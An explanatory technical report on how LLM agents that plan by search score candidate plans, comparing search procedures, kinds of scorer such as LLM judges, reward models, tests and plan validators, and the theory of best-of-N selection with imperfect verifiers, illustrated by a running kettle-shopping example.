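# Evaluation signals for search-based planning in LLM agents: scoring functions, their failures and reward hacking

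## What it means for an agent to plan by search

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. An LLM agent connects such a model to an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository. The model receives a task and generates an action, software executes it, and the model receives the result before generating the next action. An agent plans by search when it generates several possible courses of action, scores them, and acts on the best-scoring one.

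Search is one of the oldest techniques in artificial intelligence. It was used by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go. The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program can check the result of any line of play it follows to the end. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* that web tasks lack such clear rewards and win conditions. Search on these tasks has to use a score as a substitute for task success, meaning whether the plan achieves what the user wanted, and the score can differ from actual success.

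### The parts of the system

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A user asks a web agent to order the cheapest in-stock red kettle under 30 dollars. The agent tries out its ideas on a copy of the shop, which software can reset after each trial, and then carries out its chosen plan on the real site. It has three candidate plans, a candidate plan being any complete or partial sequence of actions that the search may choose:

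- Plan A filters for red kettles in stock, sorts them by price and orders the first one, at 24 dollars. It succeeds.
- Plan B types "red kettle" into the search box, sorts by price and orders the first result, at 19 dollars. That kettle is white. The shop uses one photograph for all colours, so the run ends on a page that thanks the customer and shows a red kettle.
- Plan C has applied the right filters and opened the page of the 24-dollar kettle, but has not yet put it in the basket. It is unfinished and promising.

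The generator is the language model that proposes actions or whole plans. Because the model samples its output from a probability distribution, it can make different proposals for the same web page on different tries. Koh and colleagues prompt their model 20 times at each step, count how often each action comes up and keep the five most frequent. A planner can instead ask for a list of options in a single response, although Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, notes that these options often vary less.

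The scorer assigns a number or a verdict to a candidate plan. It may be a prompt to the same language model, a separately trained model or a suite of software tests, and researchers also call it a verifier, discriminator, evaluator or value function. The score is a judgement of the outcome for finished plans such as A and B, but it can only be a forecast for plan C, which is unfinished. Sharon separates the heuristic that rates partial plans from the goal test that accepts or rejects complete ones, and observes that some earlier work did not separate the two.

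The search procedure is ordinary software that selects which plans to extend, drop or execute. In Sharon's account, this software controls the whole search and calls the language model only at fixed points, to propose next steps and sometimes to rate them. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) divides language agents into the same three parts, which it calls the generator, discriminator and planning method.

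The environment is whatever the agent's actions change, and its most important property for search is whether the agent can undo those actions. When a model works through a mathematics problem, the environment is the text written so far, and the model can go back by discarding a few lines. Going back is harder on websites. Koh and colleagues found that a browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed, so their agent returns to a previous state by resetting the site and replaying its earlier actions. An order placed on a live shop is difficult to undo at all. For real deployments, they suggest a classifier that would stop the search from executing such actions, or a learned model of the site in which the agent could try them first.

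### Taking the first action, or comparing several

An agent without search commits to whatever action it samples first. If that action is a mistake, every later step starts from a worse position, and the errors compound. In an example from Koh and colleagues, an agent had to find a post containing a particular image on a classified-ads site. It failed when it took the first sampled action at every step, whereas search let it back out of the bad path and try another.

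In the kettle task, an agent that happens to start with plan B's query will probably sort by price and buy the white kettle. An agent that searches can also generate plan A and compare the two. The comparison helps only if the scorer ranks A above B, and the photograph makes that difficult.

The scores affect only this choice and leave the model unchanged. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, use this to distinguish them from the rewards of reinforcement learning, a training method that uses rewards to alter the model's parameters and so changes its behaviour on later tasks.

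### Four search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest form of search. The generator produces N complete plans, the scorer rates each, and the agent acts on the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues call this re-ranking. The agent must generate all N plans before it uses any scores. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on coding agents, contrasts this with choosing among several next actions at a single step. Choosing step by step can save computation by sampling alternatives only where the decision matters, but the scorer must then judge actions before their consequences appear.

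Beam search builds plans in layers. At each step the generator extends every surviving partial plan in several ways, the scorer rates all the extensions, and the procedure keeps the best k. The work stays modest because the number of surviving plans grows only in proportion to the depth of the search. However, as Sharon explains, a plan dropped from the beam cannot return. If the beam holds two plans and A and B outscore C at one step, C is lost, no matter how good its next step would have been.

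Best-first search keeps unexplored alternatives available for longer. Koh and colleagues' agent maintains a queue of states it has reached but not yet examined. In each round, it takes the highest-priority state, scores it, samples up to five next actions, executes each one and adds the resulting states to the queue. A new state carries its parent's score until the agent examines it, because scoring it immediately would require more resets of the site. The search ends when a state scores above a threshold or the agent has examined 20 states, and the agent then goes to the best state it has found. The score governs the order of exploration and the stopping point as well as the final choice. If plan B's thank-you page passes the threshold early, the agent stops without examining plan C.

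Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gathers statistics over many trial runs. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, breaks it into four phases. In selection, the procedure walks down the tree of actions tried so far, choosing at each state s the action a with the highest value of

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier trials that took the action, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the action was taken there, and w sets how strongly the procedure favours rarely tried actions. Suppose the agent has visited the shop's homepage ten times, using the search box eight times with an average result of 0.6 and browsing by category twice with an average of 0.5. With w = 1, the value is about 1.14 for the search box and 1.57 for browsing, so the next trial browses by category despite its lower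 average.

In expansion, the generator adds new actions where the walk ends. In simulation, the agent or a model of the environment continues from there, usually until the plan is complete, and receives a score. Backing up carries that score to every step on the path, raising or lowering each Q and adding one to each count. A single high score for plan B makes every step that led to it look better, including the harmless ones shared with other plans. Some versions back up the maximum result instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for programming, where tests either pass or fail, and the average for tasks such as mathematics, where results vary more.

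Real systems often combine these procedures. The tree search that Chen and colleagues tested picks the highest-scored partial plan from a stored list, as best-first search does. But it scores each new step by completing the plan several times and taking the best result, which is closer to MCTS. Li also describes LATS, an agent that runs its MCTS simulations in the actual environment, so it suits only tasks whose actions it can undo.

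### Coverage and selection

Whatever the procedure, a search over complete plans succeeds only under two conditions. At least one candidate must be correct, and the scorer must pick a correct one. The probability of the first is called coverage, and the overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = coverage × P(the scorer picks a correct plan, given that there is one).

In the kettle task, plan A satisfies the first condition. But if the scorer gives A 0.8, B 0.9 and C 0.6, selection fails and the agent orders a white kettle. Without plan A, no scorer could select a finished plan that works, so the agent would have to extend C or generate something new.

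Generating and comparing more candidates directly increases coverage. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then N attempts give a coverage of 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 20%, that is 67% with five attempts and 97% with sixteen. Selection does not automatically improve, because extra attempts also add wrong plans that the scorer might rank above a correct one.

Studies of coding agents measure the two conditions separately. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has an agent make 16 attempts at each software problem and compares three ways of choosing among the resulting patches (proposed code changes). The first takes the patch that the scorer under test ranks highest. The second uses the benchmark's own tests and succeeds whenever any attempt did, so its success rate is the coverage, which is the upper limit for selection. The third chooses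 at random. The gap between the first two is the loss from imperfect selection. *EGSS* (2026), also on coding agents, identifies the final choice of patch as a key bottleneck and adds that a majority vote is an unreliable remedy, because several attempts can converge on the same plausible but incorrect fix.

### Why the agent cannot look up the answer

Benchmarks include a way to check whether an agent succeeded. Each task in WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which Koh and colleagues tested their agent, comes with a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. To write it, someone had to work out in advance what success would look like. A user who asks for a kettle supplies no such function. Chen and colleagues observe that the solutions to new problems are unknown and that thorough test cases take a lot of work to write.

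The agent may also be unable to see some of the relevant information. The shop's database records the colour of the 19-dollar kettle, but the agent sees only what the pages display. Unfinished plans pose a more basic problem, because their success depends on actions that nobody has taken yet. *SWE-VERIFIER* describes this formally. The reward belongs to the whole run, but the agent must commit to one action at a time. It cannot observe the true value of each action, written Q, when it chooses, so the scorer provides an estimate.

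Some tasks come close to being exceptions. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, a program can check whether the finished expression is right. Software tests can do the same for code, to the extent that they capture what the user wanted. However, Sharon's survey marks several mathematics systems whose finished answers were checked against a reference answer, a check the agent could not have run itself. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), by contrast, the search for bug fixes uses the results of running the repository's code and has no access to the hidden tests that grade the final patch.

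### Where agents search in 2026

Commercial coding agents offer best-of-N as a product feature. OpenAI announced that its coding agent Codex can produce several responses to one task so that the user can pick the best approach; the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* reproduces the announcement. The user is therefore the scorer. The command-line version runs up to four independent attempts, according to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a third-party guide.

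Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to whole programs over many rounds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A programmer provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system draws earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. The ranking can also take account of features such as program length, so that one successful design does not crowd out the others. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

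The evaluator's score is also distinct from task success here. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents evolved rules for packing items into bins. The score came from 100 hidden sequences of items, and the researchers then tested the resulting rules on sequences that the search had not used.

Machine-learning research agents typically search over training code by proposing changes, training a model with each one, and keeping the version that scores best on held-out validation data. SELA, a 2024 system cited by Wei and colleagues, used tree search to automate machine learning in this way. Peng and colleagues describe a related system, AVO, in which a coding agent supplies the modifications for an evolutionary search. The search ran for several days on attention kernels, the low-level routines that compute attention, a central operation in language models.

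Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, also explore alternatives, but within a single output. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) distinguishes linear thinking, which runs straight to an answer, from backtracking thinking, in which the model checks and revisits earlier decisions. This exploration can also happen without appearing as text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model that reasons in its internal activations abandoned a tentative answer in 32% of cases. Such a model has no separate scorer that an engineer could inspect or replace. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) classes exploration within a single output as sequential use of extra computation and best-of-N as parallel use. A system can do both by using a reasoning model to generate each attempt and an external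 scorer to choose among the results.

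## The kinds of score and how each is computed

In the kettle example, a scorer gave plan A 0.8, plan B 0.9 and plan C 0.6, and the agent bought a white kettle. Such scores can come from asking a language model, from the generator's own probabilities, from a model trained on earlier attempts, from running code, or from a formal description of the task. These methods use different information, and a scorer can detect a mistake only if there is some trace of it in the information the scorer receives. The shop's pages, for example, contain no direct evidence that the 19-dollar kettle is white.

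### Asking a language model

The simplest prompt asks for a one-word answer. Chen and colleagues give a model the task, a candidate program and one or two worked examples, and ask whether the program is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token, regardless of which word it generates. To produce this probability, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A single short call therefore gives a graded score, such as 0.83.

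The commercial models in Chen and colleagues' study returned only the five most probable tokens. If "Yes" was among them, the score was its probability. If only "No" appeared, the score was one minus its probability, and if neither appeared, the score was 0. The researchers expected the last case to be rare, but when it occurs, a correct plan gets the lowest possible score because of how the reply was worded.

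The probability of "Yes" does not necessarily match the chance of success. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had models judge their own answers as true or false. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one also helped, mainly on short questions.

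The paper suggests that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because they lie near the model's boundary between valid and invalid. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify for models of every size. An agent that uses one model as both generator and scorer therefore has the harder classification task. Poor calibration does no harm in best-of-N if the ranking is right, since halving every score leaves the winner unchanged. It does matter in any search that stops when a score passes a threshold.

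With a longer prompt, the model reasons before it gives a rating. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a value prompt. The model outputs either a number, for instance from 1 to 10, or a label that the designer converts into a number. In the paper's Game of 24 experiments, the model sees the remaining numbers and judges whether they can reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It might try a quick calculation (5 + 5 + 14 = 24) or notice that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The search runs the prompt three times on each partial solution and keeps the five best-rated ones at each step.

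The conversion from labels to numbers can change the ranking. Suppose one state receives "maybe" three times and another receives "sure" once and "impossible" twice. If "sure" counts 1 and "maybe" counts 0.5, the first state ranks higher, with 1.5 against 1. If "sure" counts 10 and "maybe" counts 1, the second ranks higher, with 10 against 3. The order of the verdict and the explanation in the reply also matters. Li points out that a model generates text from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it.

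Some qualities, such as the coherence of a passage, are hard to rate in isolation. For these, Yao and colleagues use a vote prompt, which presents several candidates together for the model to choose the most promising. The vote only ranks the candidates against each other, so it doesn't indicate whether they are all bad. In the kettle task, a vote prompt would compare two confirmation pages for a red kettle, one at 24 dollars and one at 19. Plan B, the 19-dollar option, would probably win because the user asked for the cheapest.

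### The web-agent value function

Koh and colleagues adapted the value prompt to websites. Their scorer receives the user's instruction, recent screenshots, the actions taken so far, the agent's reply to the user and the current web address. The prompt distinguishes three types of task and sets a criterion for each:

- For a request for information, the agent must have stopped and given the answer.
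- For a request to find a page, the last screenshot and the address must show that page.
- For a change to the site, the agent must have committed the change. A review that the agent has written but not posted counts as a failure.

The model writes out its reasoning and then a status, "success" or "failure". If the status is "failure", it also states whether the agent is on the right track. Success scores 1, failure on the right track 0.5, and any other failure or an unreadable reply 0. The scorer repeats this 20 times with random sampling and averages the scores. In tests by Koh and colleagues, the agent did better with this average than with a single judgement. They estimate that proposing an action costs about twice as much as computing a value, because the action prompt contains longer examples and a fuller representation of the page.

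In the kettle example, plan B's score of 0.9 could come from 17 judgements of "success", two of "on the right track" and one of failure, which give (17 + 2 × 0.5) / 20. Plan A's 0.8 could come from 14 successes, four "on the right track" and two failures. Plan C is unfinished, so 20 correct judgements would all be "on the right track" and give it 0.5. Its score would rise to 0.6 if four of them were "success" instead, because the request to order a kettle was misread as a request to find a product page, and one is already open.

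Averaging reduces random variation between judgements, but it cannot remove an error they all share. All 20 judgements of plan B rely on the same misleading photograph. Koh and colleagues suggest more detailed page text might improve the scorer, which depends heavily on images, but that would help here only if the shop's text named the colour. They also expect the design to transfer poorly to other work, such as software engineering, where a scorer might need records of code execution.

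### Likelihood and agreement

The generator has already assigned a probability to each action it proposed, and a search can use these probabilities as a score. The log-probability of a plan is the sum over its steps,

log P(plan) = log P(a₁ | s₁) + log P(a₂ | s₂) + … + log P(aₙ | sₙ),

where aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ. Li notes that this reuses numbers the generator has already computed and needs no further model call.

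The sum favours short plans. If every action has probability 0.7, a plan of three actions has probability 0.34 and a plan of five has 0.17. Dividing the sum by the number of steps removes this effect, but the score still measures how typical a plan is for the generator. Typing "red kettle" into a search box is a typical way to shop, so Plan B would probably score well on likelihood. It would do so even if the confirmation page showed a white kettle, because each action's probability is fixed before its result appears.

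Majority vote scores each answer by the number of attempts that produced it. The generator samples k answers, and the system returns the most frequent one. Yao and colleagues observe that this works only when the range of possible outputs is limited, as in multiple-choice questions. Two successful shopping plans rarely consist of identical clicks, so the designer has to count something coarser, such as the product ordered.

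Voting depends on errors being scattered across different answers. Suppose nine of 16 attempts order the white kettle, five order the correct one and two order other products. The vote selects the white kettle. If the eleven wrong attempts had each bought a different product, the correct kettle would have won with its five votes.

### Training a scorer on outcomes

An outcome reward model rates a finished plan. *R-PRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for mathematics, describes this rating as an overall evaluation of whether the attempt reached the correct answer. To build such a model, developers collect many attempts at tasks whose results they can check, label each attempt, and train a language model to predict the label. Chen and colleagues trained a model to output "Yes" for a correct program and "No" for a wrong one, and again used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Most of the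 work comes before deployment, after which rating each plan takes a single pass through the model.

Training can supply information that the agent's observations lack. A developer with a copy of the shop can label orders using its database, which lists the 19-dollar kettle as white. A model trained on many such tasks could learn that plans without a colour filter often lead to orders in the wrong colour, and so rank A above B without detecting this particular mistake. Ranking plans this way would be unhelpful on a shop whose search box handles colours well.

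A value model makes its prediction before the attempt is complete. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes an early example, which predicts whether it will answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know", so the model learned to predict about 2/3. The prediction comes from a value head, a small additional output layer that produces one number. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, the kind the model was trained on, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly underconfident.

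### Labelling individual steps

A process reward model rates each step of a plan. *CMCTS* (2025), a tree-search system for mathematics, shows how the rating becomes a number. The system gives the model the steps so far and the proposed next step, reads the logits for the labels "positive" and "negative", and applies softmax to those two alone:

Q = e^(positive) / (e^(positive) + e^(negative)).

Logits of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 0.82. To score a whole plan, the search has to combine the scores of its steps. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.7 and their minimum is 0.3. Wei and colleagues list the minimum for tasks that combine document retrieval with reasoning, where one bad step spoils the whole plan.

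The difficult part is obtaining labels for the steps, since a training environment normally reports only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

Human annotators marked each step in the mathematics dataset PRM800K as good, neutral or bad. Pisano and Navigli criticise the cost and coarse scale of this labelling in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026). They also note that the project accepted annotators who agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong.

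**Monte Carlo labels.** The Math-Shepherd dataset replaces the annotators with sampling. Its procedure cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model complete it several times, and uses the share of completions that reach the correct answer. Applied to the kettle task, this might give:

| State after the step | Completions | Successes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters set to red and in stock | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
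| "Red kettle" typed into the search box | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Plain search results sorted by price | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The third step lowers the chance of success because the white kettle is now the first result. Nobody had to identify that step as a mistake, although somebody had to provide a check on the final order.

Such labels take a lot of computation to produce and are noisy. A ten-step plan with eight completions per step requires 80 further attempts. If the true chance of success from a state is 50%, the standard error of a label from eight completions is about 18 percentage points, so labels of 0.25 and 0.75 would both be unsurprising. *R-PRM* mentions bias as well as noise. One source of bias is the model that writes the completions. A stronger model would notice the wrong colour more often, so the same step would get a higher label.

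**Labels from planning problems.** Pisano and Navigli use puzzles whose rules a computer can process exactly. A planning domain has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the state each action leads to. A planning problem adds a starting state and a set of goal states, and a plan is a sequence of actions from the start to a goal. The researchers write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for automated planning.

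At each state, their program picks several random actions, including impossible ones, and uses an optimal planner to work out what each would lead to. It labels each action on a five-level scale, translates the actions into English, and then takes the planner's best action to reach the next state. The right-hand column below applies these labels to an invented formal model of the shop, with the colour filter already on and the stock filter still off.

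| Label | Type of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot be executed | Paying with an empty basket |
| 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Placing a final, uncancellable order for the wrong kettle |
| 0.5 | Forces a return to an earlier state | Removing the colour filter |
| 0.75 | Valid, but not on any shortest plan | Switching to larger photographs |
| 1 | On a shortest plan | Switching on the stock filter |

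The procedure produced almost a million labelled steps from about 15,000 problems in 11 domains, including block stacking, deliveries and the Tower of Hanoi. It runs on ordinary processors and needs no samples from a language model. When Pisano and Navigli added the data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, the resulting scorers performed better on mathematical and other reasoning.

The labels follow exactly from the rules, but they are limited as guidance for an agent. The program only moves forward along optimal plans, so it never labels a step that follows a mistake, even though an agent in the middle of a search has often made one. The scale also ranks an irreversible error above an impossible action, although on a live shop an impossible click usually does no harm and a mistaken purchase cannot be undone.

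### A correct step and a promising state

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the potential for success from the current state. The two assessments can differ. Monte Carlo labels measure the potential for success, so a process reward model trained on them becomes partly a value model. The paper warns that this may limit the model's performance and ability to generalise.

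A Monte Carlo label can be high for a wrong step and low for a correct one. Suppose an agent sets the colour filter to blue by mistake. If it usually notices the blue kettles and corrects the filter, seven of eight completions may succeed, which gives the step a label of 0.88. Now suppose the agent correctly opens the page of the 24-dollar kettle, but on a shop where it fails to complete the checkout form in seven of eight attempts. That step gets a label of 0.13.

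Choosing which partial plan to extend requires a forecast of success, because a correct route is no use if the agent cannot finish it. For checking a finished solution for errors, the score needed is a judgement of correctness. A scorer's published name does not reliably indicate which of the two it provides. Wei and colleagues discuss process reward models and value functions together as scorers for unfinished solutions, and some agent papers use "process reward" for an estimate of future success.

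### A comparison of reward models for agents

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, built three scorers for agents from similar small language models and compared them on the same tasks. They chose to train a scorer rather than the generator because fine-tuning the generator on a shopping task alone lowered its results on a science task by 44 points, whereas a reward model trained only on shopping raised them by 16.

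The "explicit" reward model, a value model in this report's terms, learns from tree search. An agent explores each training task with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, completing the task several times from each new state and averaging the results. The researchers discard states with too few visits, then train a model with a value head to predict the average result for each remaining state.

The "implicit" reward model needs no labels for steps. The researchers sample 16 complete attempts per task and train a model on their final results alone. The score of a step is then

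r(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where π is the trained model's probability for the action, π_ref is the probability under a reference model, and β is a scaling constant. If training has raised the probability of an action from 0.3 to 0.6, the step scores 0.69β. A fall from 0.3 to 0.15 gives −0.69β.

The third scorer was an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the best attempt but not trained to do so. All three scorers chose among five complete attempts by an agent with 8 billion parameters on nine tasks, which covered shopping, household work, games and tool use. The reward models' training data came from three of these tasks. The baseline was the same agent with a single attempt and no search.

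| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 52.7 |
| Best of five, LLM judge | 52.1 |
| Best of five, implicit reward model | 54.7 |
| Best of five, explicit reward model | 61.5 |
| Beam search, explicit reward model | 63.3 |

Training on step labels improved results on average. The explicit model scored 57.6 with 4,000 labelled states and was still improving at 353,000. On a set of formal planning tasks, however, using any of the scorers to choose among five attempts gave worse results than making a single attempt (33.3 against 37.7 for the explicit model). With a stronger, fine-tuned generator, the implicit model matched the explicit one on household tasks. The judge that performed poorly was an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers can now use as judges.

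### Running the plan or program

An executed score comes from running something and measuring the result. For code, the usual measure is the share of tests passed, so a program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.7. Li describes a code-generation system, PG-TD, that computes this score from the tests available to the agent and gives every partial program a 0. An unfinished program normally cannot run, so a search must complete such programs before comparing them. Chen and colleagues also scored only complete programs with their prompted scorer, because language models struggled to judge partial ones in a preliminary trial.

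Wei and colleagues describe execution feedback for code as binary and reliable. It is reliable in the sense that a test normally gives the same verdict each time it runs. Whether that verdict matches task success depends on what the tests check. Suppose a developer writes four checks for the kettle order and runs them on the copy of the shop:

1. The order exists.
2. The product is a kettle.
3. It costs less than 30 dollars.
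4. No cheaper kettle appears in a search for "red kettle".

Plan B passes all four checks. Plan A fails the fourth because the search returns the white kettle at 19 dollars, so it scores 0.75. Plan C placed no order and would score 0 if the developer treated unfinished plans as PG-TD does. The scorer ran without error but ranked the wrong plan highest, because the developer used a search query as a stand-in for colour.

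Agents that train machine-learning models use a validation metric, such as the percentage of held-out examples that the new model classifies correctly. A single score can take hours to compute, and it contains sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a measurement on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a lead of half a point over another model may be due to chance.

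Evaluators in evolutionary program search, such as the one for bin-packing rules, can score a program exactly on the cases they run without measuring how it behaves on others.

### Heuristics and plan validators

Classical planners compute scores from a formal model of the task. A heuristic h(s) estimates the remaining cost from state s to a goal, so a low number is good. It is admissible if it never overestimates:

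h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s,

where h*(s) is the true lowest cost from s to a goal. The search algorithm A* always extends the state with the smallest g(s) + h(s), g(s) being the cost so far. With an admissible heuristic, the first complete plan that A* selects is a cheapest one. Any cheaper plan would still have a state waiting in the queue with a lower total, and A* would have taken that state first. Pisano and Navigli use this guarantee for their labels. Their planner runs A* with LM-Cut, an admissible heuristic that adds up the costs of actions that no plan can avoid.

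A simple heuristic counts the goal conditions still to be met. Suppose a finished order needs an item in the basket, an address and a payment, and every action costs 1. Plan C has met none of these, so h = 3. If each condition takes at least one separate action, the count is admissible. If one button does all three, the true cost is 1, so the count overestimates it and A* may return a longer plan than necessary.

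Prompted and trained scores don't have this guarantee. Koh and colleagues drew loosely on A*, but when every judgement is correct, their value function gives an unfinished state at most 0.5, however certain it is to succeed. An unfinished plan such as Plan C therefore ranks below any wrong plan that looks finished.

A plan validator checks a complete plan in the formal model. Starting from the initial state, it takes each action in turn, confirms that the action's conditions hold, and applies its effects. It accepts the plan if the final state meets the goal. The check is fast and sound, meaning that every plan it accepts reaches the goal in the model.

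The guarantee holds only if the description of the shop is accurate. Pisano and Navigli cite work in which language models generate such descriptions for external planners. If a model reads the photograph and wrongly records the 19-dollar kettle as red, the validator will accept plan B, which it would have rejected had the colour been correct.

Formal rules can also cover part of a task. Wei and colleagues describe CEDAR, a system that restricts an agent to action sequences that match a formal pattern. A rule such as "never pay before applying the stock filter" removes some bad plans with little computation, but it doesn't rank the plans that remain.

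### Combining scores

Many systems add several scores together. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, in *SPIRAL*, plan sequences of tool calls with a language model that proposes an action, another prompt that predicts its result, and a critic that rates its strategic merit. The reward for a step is

R = α R_base + (1 − α) ρ,

where R_base comes from a rule about whether the action is valid, ρ is the critic's rating, and α is 0.5 in their experiments. Another system, ALPHALLM, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward, according to Wei and colleagues.

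A second score helps when it draws on information that the first one lacks. If the last actions of plans A and B are both valid (1.0), and the critic rates A 0.8 and B 0.9, averaging the two scores gives A 0.9 and B 0.95. Adding the validity score halves the gap between the plans but leaves their order unchanged, because neither score contains any information about colour.

The table compares the main kinds of score. Its cost column leaves out the cost of generating the plans.

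| Score | Cost | When it is available | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | One short model call | Mainly for finished plans | Accepts plausible mistakes; poor calibration |
| Value or vote prompt | One or more calls with reasoning | At any step | Ranking depends on the label values, or holds only within the batch |
| Averaged screenshot judgements | About half the cost of proposing an action | At any step | All judgements share the same mistake |
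| Generator's probability | Almost none | At any step | Prefers typical plans and, without correction, short ones |
| Majority vote | Almost none, but needs many attempts | After all attempts finish | A common mistake wins |
| Outcome reward model | Labelled attempts, then one model pass | For finished plans | Relies on patterns that fail on new tasks |
| Value model | Many trial completions, then one pass | At any step | Forecast depends on the agent used in training |
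| Process reward model | Expensive step labels, then one pass per step | At any step | Approves correct steps in plans the agent cannot finish |
| Tests and program evaluators | Writing the checks and running each candidate | Once the program or plan can run | Misses requirements that no check covers |
| Validation metric | Often a full training run | After training | Mistakes chance differences for improvement |
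| Planning heuristic | A formal model, then a calculation per state | At any step | Omits facts missing from the model |
| Plan validator | A formal model, then a fast check | For complete plans | Accepts plans that work only in the model |

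## Theory: choosing the best-scored of many complete plans

When best-of-N uses an imperfect scorer, its success rate may level off far below coverage as it generates more plans, or it may rise for a while and then fall. The outcome depends on how the system uses the scores and on which plans score highest. The simplest scorer gives only a verdict, such as a test suite that a program passes or fails.

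### Scorers that accept or reject

Suppose the system generates N complete plans, the scorer accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted plan at random. If the scorer rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, derives the chance of success from three quantities:

- p, the solve rate, is the probability that a single candidate is correct.
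- t, the true positive rate, is the share of correct candidates that the scorer accepts.
- f, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

The probability that a candidate is correct and passes is a = tp. Adding the wrong candidates that pass gives the total probability of acceptance, s = a + f(1 − p). At least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, which is the scorer's precision on that task. Multiplying the two gives

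P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same, so success never falls, but it can't exceed a/s.

If a scorer accepts 90% of correct plans and 10% of wrong ones, then on a task with a solve rate of 0.2, a is 0.18 and s is 0.26, so the limit is 0.69. On a harder task with a solve rate of 0.02, the limit is 0.16.

| N | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.02 | Coverage, p = 0.02 |
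|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

The scorer is equally accurate on both tasks, but the harder one has 49 wrong plans for every correct one. With a 10% false positive rate, the scorer therefore accepts far more wrong plans than correct ones. The false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.8% to bring the limit back to 0.69.

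With a single candidate, the scorer can only lower the success rate, because a rejection leaves nothing to submit. In the example, the rate falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Iyengar found a larger loss in data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When the agent had one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a language-model scorer cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

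The formula also implies that the search can stop once the scorer accepts a plan. The chance that the submission is correct is then a/s, and further candidates do not improve it. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as using the whole budget, and used 5–25% less computation.

A plan that passes only after many failed attempts deserves less trust, though, if the solve rate is unknown. If half of an agent's tasks have a solve rate of 0.2 and the other half 0.02, with the same scorer as before, a plan that passes on the first attempt is correct with probability 0.53. If the first 19 attempts fail the check and the twentieth passes, the probability is only 0.19, because the rejections make it more likely that the task is a hard one. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, proves a similar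 result and reports that the measured share of false positives rose with the number of attempts needed to get a pass.

### Independence and differences between tasks

The formula is exact only if the candidates for a given task are independent. Iyengar notes that it does not account for duplicate or near-duplicate answers, which may bias its predictions, especially when N is large. Plans from a beam search would also break the assumption, since many of them share their opening steps. If one of those steps is wrong, every plan that contains it fails.

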